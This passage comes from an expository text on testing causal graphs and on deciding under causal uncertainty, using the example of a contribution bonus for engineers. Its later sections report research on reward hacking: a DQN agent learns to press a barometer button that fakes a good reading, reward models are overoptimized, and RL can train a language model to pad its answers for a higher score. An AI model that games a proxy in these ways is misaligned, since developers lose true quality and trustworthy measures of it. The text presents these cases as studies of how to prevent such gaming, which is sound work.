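An accident can supply the same kind of knowledge. Suppose a software error credits one engineer with years of old company code and raises her contribution score to 4. The firm knows that the error affected only the count. If contributions cause skill, the equation used so far predicts that her skill is about 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8. She takes a test and scores 0, which is three standard deviations below the prediction. A gap that large in either direction would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. If skill causes contributions, 0 is an ordinary score. Her result is therefore enough to reject the first graph, which the firm could not do with any number of ordinary records.

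Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, turn this idea into a set of tests. They give each variable an outlier score, defined as

S(x) = −ln P(a value at least as extreme as x)

so a one-in-a-thousand value scores 6.9. The conditional version uses the probability given the values of the variable's direct causes in the assumed graph. The engineer's skill scores 5.9 under X → Y.

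The tests leave out the root cause, which is the variable where the trouble began. If the graph is right, every other variable responded normally to its causes. The conditional scores then behave like independent draws from one known distribution, so an analyst can calculate how surprising they are together. Adding the scores works best when the graph has many moderate errors, while taking the largest works best for a single large error. An analyst can also count the scores above a threshold or compare their whole distribution with the expected one.

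Estimating conditional probabilities is hard when a variable has many causes, so three of the tests have a simpler version that scores each variable separately. It relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a graph says that a slow database delays a web page. During an incident, the database has a slowdown of a size seen about a third of the time (a score of about 1), while the page has a one-in-1,100 delay (a score of 7). If the graph is right and the page was working normally, the probability that the score rises by 6 or more from the database to the page should be at most about e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. The simpler version assumes that no two variables are connected by more than one route.

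The tests are good at detecting graphs that give an affected variable no causes, or only causes that the incident didn't reach. They are also good at detecting graphs that treat a variable's effects as its causes. Outliers usually weaken as they spread from cause to effect, so a reversed arrow tends to make a weaker outlier look like the source of a stronger one. With a correlation of 0.6 in a linear normal model, the effect's score is typically at most 0.6² = 36% of the cause's.

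Orchard and colleagues simulated 20-variable graphs with 1,000 ordinary cases and a single outlier. Their tests rejected fewer graphs as the experts' knowledge increased, and simpler versions of the tests missed more errors. The tests were only slightly weaker when the root cause was unknown, provided the analyst could set an upper limit on the number of root causes. A rival approach ran a discovery algorithm and rejected any graph outside the resulting equivalence class. It rejected nearly every graph, including the true ones.

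Orchard and colleagues then tested a graph that engineers use in practice. Services in a cloud application call one another, and engineers often assume that delays travel in the opposite direction to the calls, from the service called to the caller. The researchers tested this reversed call map on 18 incidents in the PetShop application under different levels of traffic. In the permutation test, the map did better than random in every traffic condition. The outlier tests rejected it more often than chance would explain, and under heavy traffic they rejected it for almost every incident. The map is related to the true structure but doesn't match it, much like the five-variable graph with one arrow backwards.

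Orchard and colleagues checked the tests on the light tunnel from the Causal Chambers, whose builders know its graph. The simpler tests rejected that graph no more often than their stated error rate. The conditional versions rejected it slightly too often, which the researchers think may be due to errors in estimating the conditional scores. A borderline rejection from a conditional test is therefore weak evidence against a graph.

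If a firm notices the engineer with the inflated count because her score and skill look so mismatched, and then tests the graph on her, it has chosen the evidence to fit, and the probabilities no longer hold. The software error also raised her count without any extra work by her. Her case therefore shows that crediting people with old code doesn't teach them anything, but it is little evidence of the effect of paying them to write new code.

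### Do graphs learned from subsets agree?

An analyst who doesn't know the true graph can still check whether a causal discovery method contradicts itself. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) proposes running the method on different subsets of the variables and comparing the resulting graphs, which should be compatible if they describe the same world.

For example, suppose free evenings affect both contributions and skill, contributing doesn't improve skill, and the firm didn't record free evenings. It recorded the publishing policy, which affects only contributions, and whether each engineer won a place on a training course in a lottery, which affects only skill. The PC algorithm makes the mistake described earlier when run on policy, contributions and skill, and returns a graph in which skill causes contributions. When run on course, contributions and skill, it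 makes the opposite mistake and returns a graph in which contributions cause skill. The contradiction between the two graphs exposes the false assumption that the firm had recorded every common cause.

Passing this check means less than failing it. If the commute replaces the course, both runs point from skill to contributions, so the graphs agree even though both are wrong. Faller and colleagues call compatibility a necessary condition for good performance, but argue that it is strong evidence when compatible graphs would put tight constraints on the data. The check also applies to the algorithm's performance on this dataset, not to a graph someone has drawn. Orchard and colleagues note that it doesn't by itself give a statistical test with a known error rate.

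### Outcomes the proxy cannot affect

A negative control is an outcome that a suspected common cause could affect but the proxy can't. If the proxy predicts that outcome, something other than the proxy's effect is producing the correlation.

The firm could use two controls. One is the skills test that engineers took before they were hired, since this year's contributions can't change an old result. The other is whether they passed an evening course in Spanish, which takes free time but has nothing to do with code.

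| Source of the 0.6 correlation | Contributions with the old skills test | Contributions with the Spanish course |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions cause skill | None | None |
| Skill causes contributions | Positive | None |
| Free evenings cause both | Positive | Positive |

The two controls together distinguish all three structures, which the policy variable alone could not do. A negative control gives the analyst another implied independence to test, and it works here because the added variable's place in the graph is partly known.

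That knowledge can be wrong. Someone who contributes a lot this year probably also did so before joining, and those earlier contributions may have improved the old test result. The first control would then raise a false alarm. A control can also miss a common cause, because it only detects those that affect it. If engineers contribute more when they have a good mentor, and the mentor also teaches them, the Spanish course will not reveal the mentor's influence.

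A positive result also doesn't measure the bias. If contributions correlate with the Spanish course at 0.3, the firm can't subtract 0.3 from 0.6, because free evenings may matter more for coding than for Spanish.

### Invariance across environments

Records from several places or periods offer another way to test a graph. If contributions cause skill, the equation that turns contributions into skill should be the same in every office, even if some offices contribute far more than others. This property is called invariance. Researchers usually assume that the target's own equation stays the same while other things change.

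Invariant causal prediction, which the statistician Jonas Peters and his co-authors introduced in 2016, searches for causes by testing for this property.

1. Choose a set of features, which may be empty.
2. Predict the target from that set, and test whether one equation, with one spread of errors, fits all environments.
3. Repeat for every possible set, and keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the features that belong to every set that passed.

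Suppose the firm has two offices. Teams in office B publish more freely, so their contributions are 1 unit higher on average. The office has no direct effect on anything else.

| True structure | Average skill, office A and office B | Average skill at X = 1, office A and office B | Set that passes | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions cause skill | 0 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | Contributions | Contributions |
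| Skill causes contributions | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0 | Empty set | None |
| Free evenings cause both | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0 | Empty set | None |

The difference between the offices plays the same role as the policy variable. If the offices were alike, every set would pass, including the empty one, so the method would report no causes even if contributions did teach people.

Step 4 matters because a stable relationship may not be causal. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom's relation to the disease differs between two groups of patients with different skin tones, while the other symptom's relation may not. If the second relation is the same in both groups, the causes give a stable prediction either alone or together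 with that symptom. Keeping only the features common to both sets leaves only the causes.

The method can go wrong when the offices differ in something unrecorded that affects skill. Suppose free evenings increase both contributions and skill, and engineers in office B have one standard deviation more free time. Average skill is then 0.77 higher in office B, but only 0.31 higher among engineers with equal contributions. With a few dozen engineers per office, the test may well detect the larger gap and miss the smaller one. The method would then reject the empty set, accept contributions, and wrongly report them as a cause.

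*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) uses the idea to build small sets of decision rules. One of its tasks is to predict health care use, with the type of health insurance as the environment. The method picked more causal features than the ordinary version on four of six datasets. Restricting the model to causes made its predictions less accurate, but not drastically.

### Do causal features forecast better in new places?

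If causal relationships are invariant across settings, a model that uses only causes should keep working in a new hospital or country.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied this question using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had natural domains, such as groups of patients. Drawing on published research, they labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected the feature. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider "arguably causal" set added features like obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but which people also change after a diagnosis.

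Models trained on all the features were more accurate in all 16 tasks, in both the original domain and the new one. They also lost no more accuracy between domains than the causal models did. Adding effects of the target, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, improved accuracy in new domains. Machine learning methods designed to find invariant relationships typically did no better than standard models trained on the causal or arguably causal features. PC and invariant causal prediction either failed to run or chose features that were no better than the hand-picked ones. In an early abstract, Nastl and Hardt concluded that people who want to generalise might as well train the best possible model on all the features.

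They don't claim to have refuted the theory, which guarantees only that a causal model has the best worst-case accuracy when features can shift by any amount, the data include all direct causes of the target, and the target's own equation stays fixed. A non-causal model can still be more accurate under ordinary shifts. In the office example, suppose skill causes contributions and the firm forecasts skill from contributions using office A's equation. The average squared error in office A is 0.64, compared with 1 for a forecast that ignores contributions. If contributions in another office are higher by d for unrelated reasons, the error becomes 0.64 + 0.36d². Ignoring contributions is more accurate only when d is above 1, a shift of a full standard deviation.

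The labels also leave out a lot of information. In the two intensive-care tasks, only 5 of the 7,491 features were in the causal set. Even if all five were true causes, the models almost certainly lacked others.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by examining the three datasets with the largest gaps. Many of the features labelled causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, had the least stable relationships with the target, while the relationships for many features labelled non-causal hardly changed. A true and complete causal mechanism should not behave like this, so they suspect that some labels were wrong or that common causes went unrecorded. They conclude that the earlier study shows that the assumptions of causal generalisation failed, not that causal models generalise badly.

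That is close to what Nastl and Hardt had already said, and it doesn't change the practical result. If researchers who consult the medical and social literature can't assemble a feature set that meets the assumptions, a firm working only from a spreadsheet probably can't either.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the non-causal features reverse their relation to the target between training and testing. The causal model then does better, as expected. But they calculate the target directly from these features, which by the usual reading makes the features causes whose effect has flipped. The simulation therefore shows that a model predicts less well when a relationship it relies on reverses, causal or not, but it doesn't show how often non-causal relationships reverse.

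Other results also suggest that restricting a model helps mainly under severe shifts. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious features to clinical data and found that specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the added correlation was extreme. In that case, ordinary models did worse than chance once the correlation flipped, and the specialised methods still did poorly. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example where a causally constrained model has a larger error than an unconstrained one on familiar data, but a smaller error after the correlations among the features change.

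Kostin and colleagues work out how much a few labelled cases from the new place can help in linear models. The analyst has several candidate feature sets, any of which may be invariant, and uses the new cases to choose among them. This works reliably only if the best candidate beats the others by at least about ln(k)/n in squared error, where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of new cases. Below that margin, no method can reliably use the causal knowledge. Large shifts create large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new place differs most from the old one.

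### Good forecasts and useless levers

Restricting a model to causes may also be wrong for forecasting. In theory, the smallest set of features that contains all the available information about a target is its Markov boundary, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) tested the Markov boundary on 3,450 simulated prediction tasks with 40 to 1,000 features. Giving a model only the true boundary instead of all features reduced typical error by 35% for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and by 12% for TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. The reduction was only 2% to 4% for methods that already ignore most useless features.

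Estimated boundaries were far less useful than the true ones. Those from the most reliable of three algorithms beat the full feature set in 37% of tasks for TabPFN at 200 features, though in 99% for ridge regression. None of the three algorithms could handle the larger tables, where the true boundary helped most. Leaving out a feature that belonged in the boundary did more damage than including one that didn't. Wan and colleagues' training and test data came from the same graph, so their results don't settle the dispute about new domains, but they are another reason for forecasters to keep most of their features.

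The variables in a Markov boundary can also predict the target well even when changing them would not affect it. Suppose an engineer's skill, commute and team publishing policy all affect their contributions. The Markov boundary of skill is then contributions, commute and policy. Contributions alone explain 36% of the variation in skill. Adding commute and policy raises this to 72%, because an engineer who contributes a fair amount despite a long commute and a restrictive policy is probably very skilled. But none of the three variables affects skill, so moving everyone closer to the office would increase contributions without making anyone a better engineer.

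Accurate prediction in new domains doesn't show that a proxy is safe to optimise. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives an example with three domains in which a classifier that uses only the direct causes of the target is wrong 20% of the time in each. Another classifier uses only an effect of the target and is nearly optimal in all three, because the process that produces this effect happens to be the same in each. Someone choosing between the classifiers by their accuracy in new domains would pick the second, and would be right to use it for forecasting, but changing the effect would not change the target.

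A bonus changes why engineers contribute. If their reasons were the same in every office where the firm checked its forecasts, the firm can't use those checks to predict what will happen when the reasons change.

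## How wrong the graph must be to change the decision

A firm may test its assumed graph in every way its records allow and find that several graphs still fit, but it has to decide about the bonus anyway. Sometimes it doesn't matter which graph is right, because pushing contributions would be worthwhile under all of them or under none. Otherwise, the firm needs to know how much the effect differs between the graphs and how likely each graph is.

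### The effect under every remaining graph

In *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009) wanted to find which genes to knock down to change a bacterium's production of riboflavin (vitamin B₂), but they had only passive measurements of gene activity. Their method, which later work calls IDA, calculates the effect of a variable X on a target Y under each graph that fits the data.

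1. Find the equivalence class with the PC algorithm.
2. For each graph in the class, list the direct causes of X.
3. If Y is one of them, the effect is 0, because the graph has no cycles. Otherwise, regress Y on X and the direct causes of X. The coefficient of X is the effect.
4. Report all the effects.

If every effect in the list is positive, raising X raises Y whichever graph is true. The smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the effect, and Maathuis and colleagues use it to pick genes for laboratory experiments. The method assumes normally distributed data, faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

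Only the direct causes of X matter in step 3, so the program doesn't have to list every graph in the equivalence class. It checks which neighbours of X could be its causes without creating a new unshielded collider at X. This makes the method practical for most of a genome, even when the class is too large to list.

For contributions and skill alone, the class has two graphs, with effects of 0.6 and 0. The lower bound is therefore 0, which doesn't help the firm decide whether to push.

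Recording another variable can help even if it doesn't settle the direction of causation. Suppose contributions raise skill by 0.2 per unit, free evenings account for the rest of the correlation, and the firm has recorded the evenings. No two of the three variables are independent, even given the third, so the class contains six graphs, one for each ordering of the variables. The effect of contributions on skill is 0.6 in two of these graphs, 0.2 in one and 0 in three. (These counts are not probabilities, since the six graphs need not be equally likely.) If the firm also knows that neither contributions nor skill changes anyone's free evenings, only two graphs remain, with effects of 0.2 and 0.

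Now suppose raising an engineer's contributions by one unit costs the firm as much as 0.2 units of skill are worth. The push would break even at best, so the firm can drop it without finding out which way the arrow points. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a survey of methods for choosing interventions, uses the term "decision-relevant structure" for the parts of a graph that change which intervention to choose.

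If the firm hasn't recorded the evenings and allows for hidden common causes, it can't rule out any effect, including a harmful one, because a strong enough hidden cause could produce the correlation of 0.6 whatever the effect is. To narrow the range of possible effects, the firm has to consider how strong a hidden cause could be.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Suppose the firm regresses skill on contributions and takes the coefficient, 0.6, as the effect. If it should also have included a common cause Z, its estimate is off by the omitted-variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise the formula as

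estimate − true effect = impact × imbalance

The impact is how much skill differs per unit of Z among engineers with equal contributions. The imbalance is how much Z differs per unit of contributions. The bias is the product of the two. When free evenings are the only source of the correlation, both are √0.6, so the bias is 0.6, which is the entire estimate. In the mixed case both are √0.4, so the bias is 0.4 and the true effect is 0.2.

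Impact and imbalance depend on the units of Z, which is awkward when nobody has measured it. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the bias using shares of variance. Let A be the share of the variance in contributions that Z explains, and let B be the share that Z explains of the variance in skill left over after accounting for contributions. In this example,

size of bias = 0.8 × √(B × A / (1 − A))

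where 0.8 is the standard deviation of skill among engineers with equal contributions. A bias of 0.6 requires the square root to equal 0.75. The robustness value is the share at which this happens when A and B are equal:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here f = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which gives a robustness value of about 0.52. A hidden common cause that explains 52% of the variance in contributions and 52% of the remaining variance in skill would remove the whole effect, but one that explains less of both could not.

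A cause can also remove the effect when one share is above 52% and the other is below. In the pure common-cause structure, free evenings remove it by explaining 60% of the variance in contributions and 37.5% of the remaining variance in skill. A cause that explains all the remaining variance in skill needs to explain only 36% of the variance in contributions to remove the effect.

The bonus stops being worthwhile before the effect reaches zero. At a cost of 0.2 per unit, a bias of 0.4 in the estimate of 0.6 is enough to remove the net benefit, so the relevant f is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the robustness value falls to 39%. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but not more robust to a hidden cause.

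The robustness value also depends on the assumption that the arrow points the right way. If skill causes contributions, including every common cause in the regression would not reveal it, so a high robustness value does not protect against a reversed arrow.

For outcomes that either happen or don't, epidemiologists often use the E-value, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* credits to VanderWeele and Ding. If RR is the risk ratio, meaning the outcome's frequency in one group divided by its frequency in the other, then

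E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. If contributors were twice as likely as other engineers to pass a skills test, the E-value would be 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. A hidden cause could fully explain the difference if its risk ratios with contributing and with passing were both 3.41, but not if both were lower. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) points out that, as with the robustness value, a weaker link on one side requires a stronger link on the other.

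### Comparing hidden causes with measured ones

Whether a hidden cause could plausibly explain 52% of the variation depends on the setting. Analysts often judge this by comparing the hidden cause with a variable they have measured.

Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages were more favourable to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. They used gender as a benchmark because the attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers but singled out women for sexual violence. A hidden cause as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1% in injury. Both are below 13.9%, so such a cause could not remove the effect. Even a cause three times as strong would leave about a third of the estimate, though what was left might no longer be statistically significant.

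The comparison is only as good as the argument that gender mattered more than any unrecorded factor. A firm that has recorded job titles but not free evenings has no such argument for job titles.

Benchmarks can mislead even when the analyst is right about which variable is stronger. Cinelli and Hazlett criticise the informal practice of reading a measured variable's strength directly from the regression, because the hidden cause distorts that number too. For example, when free evenings cause both contributions and skill, the publishing policy has no effect on skill, but the hidden cause makes the two correlate at −0.43 among engineers with equal contributions. An analyst who used the policy as a benchmark would therefore credit it with explaining 19% of the remaining variance in skill.

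Cinelli and Hazlett replace the informal comparison with a formal bound. The analyst states how many times more variance the hidden cause could explain than the measured one, and a formula gives the largest possible bias. The bound therefore depends on a multiple that the analyst has to supply. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a caution from the literature that bias from measured variables may not be informative about bias from unmeasured ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that researchers can define the relative importance of measured and unmeasured variables in many ways, each leading to a different robustness check.

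### The break-even probability

The firm needs a probability to weigh the bonus against its cost, and a robustness value isn't one. Let p be the probability that contributions cause skill with an effect of 0.6, and suppose the effect is otherwise 0. A push of one unit then gains 0.6p − 0.2 on average, which is positive only if p is above one third.

*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) recommends this kind of averaging instead of the usual practice of treating the most probable graph as true. The two methods can lead to different decisions. At p = 0.4, pushing is useless in the more probable graph, so a firm that relied on that graph would do nothing. A firm that averaged would push and gain 0.04 per unit on average. If the cost were 0.4 and p were 0.6, a firm that relied on the more probable graph would push and lose 0.04 per unit on average.

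A harmful branch raises the threshold. Suppose that if the push doesn't work, it lowers skill by 0.2, as it did when contributing displaced better mentored work. The average gain is then 0.6p − 0.2(1 − p) − 0.2, and p has to exceed one half. In general, the push pays if

p > (cost + harm) / (benefit + harm)

Kaptein compared the two approaches in 6,400 simulations with two variables, for decisions about how strongly to intervene. Averaging gave lower losses overall, especially in small samples, where the causal direction was hardest to determine. But Kaptein deliberately generated data with curved relationships or uneven noise, which discovery methods can use to infer that direction, and included no hidden common causes.

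Averaging the actions that different graphs recommend can also fail. Kaptein describes a decision in which only a large push in either direction achieves anything, and the two graphs imply effects of opposite sign. The average of the two recommended pushes is near zero, which fails under both graphs. A firm that instead calculates the average loss of each possible push, as Kaptein's own definition requires, would not choose a push near zero.

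The main difficulty is estimating p. Kaptein says that there is no general method for calculating the probability of a graph from data, and that averaging over badly calibrated probabilities can do worse than choosing one graph. In the linear normal example, the data don't favour either direction, so p has to come from what the firm knows about engineers. The firm doesn't need an exact figure, though. If every manager's estimate lies between 0.5 and 0.8, the bonus passes the one-third threshold whichever is right.

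### More records, another variable or a trial

If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the firm may want more evidence first. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell whether more records of the same kind could help. The method takes the graph as given, including where hidden common causes may act, and requires discrete variables. It calculates the range of possible effects for every data distribution compatible with the sample. Effects that lie in all of these ranges will probably remain possible however many records the analyst adds. If these effects include both positive and negative values, the analyst should measure another variable, such as an instrument, or run a trial.

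In one simulation with 1,000 cases, the effects common to every range went from −0.26 to 0.56. These included both negative and positive effects, so more cases would not have settled the decision. Adding an instrument narrowed them to 0.02 to 0.44. With a second instrument and 10,000 cases, all the effects that were still possible were positive, and the method recommended the action.

Rahman and colleagues also studied how having more than two children affects whether mothers work. Using records of 92,000 families, they bounded the effect between −0.57 and 0.36. When they added an instrument, whether the first two children were of the same sex, they got a narrower range, −0.33 to 0.22, from only 2,000 families. They say their bounds suggest a negative effect, in line with an earlier study, but both ranges include zero, so the bounds alone don't establish the sign.

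A trial of the bonus would address the question more directly. Its value depends on how likely it is to change the decision. Suppose the firm gives a random half of about 90 engineers a bonus that raises their contributions by one unit. This trial can detect an effect of 0.6 with 80% power. The firm then extends the bonus to everyone else only if the trial finds a significant improvement. Without a harmful branch, and before subtracting the cost of the trial, the average gains per engineer outside the trial are as follows.

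| Probability that contributions cause skill | Best choice without a trial | After a perfect trial | After a trial of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (don't push) | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 | 0 (either) | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 (push) | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 (push) | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The trial is most valuable at the threshold, where the firm has no reason to prefer one choice over the other. At p = 0.5 it adds about 0.06 units of skill per engineer. That comes to nearly 60 units if the firm has 1,000 more engineers to decide about, but only about 1 unit if it has 20, which may not justify the work of running the trial.

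At p = 0.9, following the trial's result is worse than simply pushing, because a trial with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five. A firm that is fairly confident should let an insignificant result lower p and then check whether p is still above the threshold. A trial is more valuable when pushing could do harm. If the possible harm is 0.2, a perfect trial is worth 0.20 per engineer at the new threshold of one half, compared with 0.13 at the old threshold.

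The firm doesn't have to learn the whole graph before it experiments. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses which variables to set to raise a reward, and argues that learning the graph first is not the best strategy. The methods for unknown graphs in *Causal Bayesian Optimization* choose each intervention for what it would reveal about both the graph and the best achievable outcome. The survey distinguishes this problem from that of an analyst who trusts a single wrong graph and so would see no reason to run the trial.

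## Controlled experiments on learning systems and reward models

The firm would need months and about 90 engineers to run a trial of the bonus. Researchers who study learning systems need much less time and far fewer people for an experiment, because they can build the causal structure themselves, or change one feature of an input and run the model again.

### A barometer with a button

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) tests two standard learning algorithms on a small problem about a dog that wants to wear its coat on a walk if it rains and leave it at home if it's sunny. Air pressure, which the dog can't observe, affects both the reading on a barometer in the house and the weather in the next period. Each matches the pressure 90% of the time. Because the reading and the weather share this cause, the reading is a useful forecast. The barometer also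 has a button that sets the reading to high, but pressing it doesn't affect the weather.

In each period the dog can wait, press the button, or leave with or without the coat. Going without the coat in the sun earns 8 points, wearing it in the rain earns 4, and the wrong choice loses 8. Waiting or pressing loses 1 point. After a natural high reading, the sun shines 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so leaving without the coat earns 5.1 points on average. After a press, the pressure is as likely to be low as high, so leaving without the coat earns 0 on average. The best strategy is to wait for a high reading that the button didn't produce.

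DQN and A2C are both reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Ashton trained each ten times. DQN learned to press the button in all ten runs and averaged 2.05 points. A2C learned to wait in all ten and averaged 4.15. DQN also learned to wait when it could observe the pressure.

Ashton's hypothesis is that the two algorithms get different results because they learn from different data. DQN learns off-policy, from stored experience gathered under many strategies. That data includes the reading but not whether a press produced it, so the good results of natural high readings also count in favour of forced ones. A2C learns on-policy, only from the strategy it is currently following, so a strategy of pressing gets the poor results that pressing produces. Ashton adds that including earlier actions in the data might fix DQN's error. A2C's success may be peculiar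 to this toy problem.

### Learning a reward from preferences

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on a reward model, a predictor of human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 to an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only the differences between those scores.

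Developers then use the score, which is the proxy, either to select among answers or to change the language model that writes them. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the model to write higher-scoring answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the pressure increases. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the target and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Optimising against a small model first raised the gold score and then lowered it. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

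d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the original ones. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone by d = α/β.

Gao and colleagues also suggested that length might correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model could then learn to reward length, and optimising it would give longer answers that are no better. They didn't test this suggestion. They attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal effects, in which answers move outside the range of the training data.

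The length example applies more to reinforcement learning than to best-of-n. Picking the longest of several existing answers still tends to pick a better one, because longer answers are usually more informative. Reinforcement learning can remove this connection between length and quality by training the language model to pad its answers. Later work has varied attributes such as length directly.

### When preference data support a causal reading

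Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, model a prompt and its two answers as the treatment and a person's choice between the answers as the outcome. They aim to predict what people would choose if shown a different pair. Recorded choices are enough to make this prediction under three assumptions.

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one that the person would make on seeing that prompt and that pair.
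- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded affects both which texts people see and which ones they prefer.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Positivity can't realistically hold for raw text, because almost no possible answers appear in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe texts by latent factors, which are underlying features such as truthfulness, tone and length. If these factors capture everything in a text that affects the reward, and every combination of them can occur, then a model can predict the reward for a new answer from earlier answers with the same factor values. In practice, some combinations are rare. For example, few answers are both complete and short, because complete answers usually need some length.

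One experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. The reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and the preferred answer in each pair was always the one with the higher reward. Each training set had 15,000 pairs, and the correlation between the difference in truthfulness and the difference in instruction-following varied across sets. Only pairs in which each answer scores higher on one factor show how the reward trades the two off. If the two differences are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, the expected share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π.

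| Correlation in training | Share of trade-off pairs (formula) | Accuracy on new pairs like the training data | Accuracy on trade-off pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy hardly changes on the ordinary test but falls by 6.7 points on trade-off pairs. The first row shows that these pairs are harder anyway. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so this isn't an extreme case. Both factors affect the reward, so a reward model can go wrong in this way without any spurious feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the problem statistical because enough data would solve it unless the correlation were perfect.

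### People who write their own prompts

Unconfoundedness fails when the people who rate the answers also wrote the questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions and prefer more technical answers.

For example, suppose half of all users are experts, who prefer the answer with more jargon 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If experts write 90% of the technical questions, users will prefer the answer with more jargon in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of the recorded comparisons on those questions. If researchers assigned the questions at random, the figure would be 55%. Random assignment removes the arrow from a person's expertise to the question, just as setting everyone's contributions removed the arrow from free evenings to contributions.

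The case study uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. In one part, people asked for help and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and judged which answer was less harmful. The original data therefore don't show which answer to a provocative prompt people would find more helpful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version in which other researchers had filled such gaps with artificial ratings.

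The experiment then varied the share of training examples in which the prompt type matched the rater's aim, from half, where the two are unrelated, to all, as in the original data. Every reward model was given the rater's aim. The base model took it as an additional input. A two-headed model built a shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each aim. An adversarial version added a network trained to predict the aim from the representation, and trained the representation to make that prediction fail.

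| Training prompts that match the rater's aim | Base | Two heads | Two heads with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

These accuracies are for mismatched examples, such as a provocative prompt rated for helpfulness. The adversary helped most when the confounding was strong but some mismatched examples remained. When none remained, it had nothing to learn from and did slightly worse than the base model. On matched examples in that condition, however, it scored 68.4% against the base model's 64.1%, so a developer with only the original data would see the improvement and miss the failure on mismatched examples.

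In practice nobody records each user's aim, so the confounding would be harder to correct. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices and collecting preferences between answers that differ in one factor.

### Editing answers during training

CROME, a method from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write such pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts with a graph in which an answer has causal attributes, such as factual accuracy, and spurious ones, such as formatting. Only the causal attributes affect the true reward. The method has four steps.

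1. A language model lists the causal attributes that matter for the task.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The version with the better attribute gets the label "preferred".
3. The method also takes pairs of original or rewritten answers, attaches an unrelated question to them, and labels each pair a tie.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

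The ties are meant to remove spurious preferences. A thorough explanation of photosynthesis and a shortened version of it are equally useless as answers to a question about train times. If the reward model still scores the long one higher, it is rewarding length for its own sake. For a score difference Δ between tied answers, the training penalty is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

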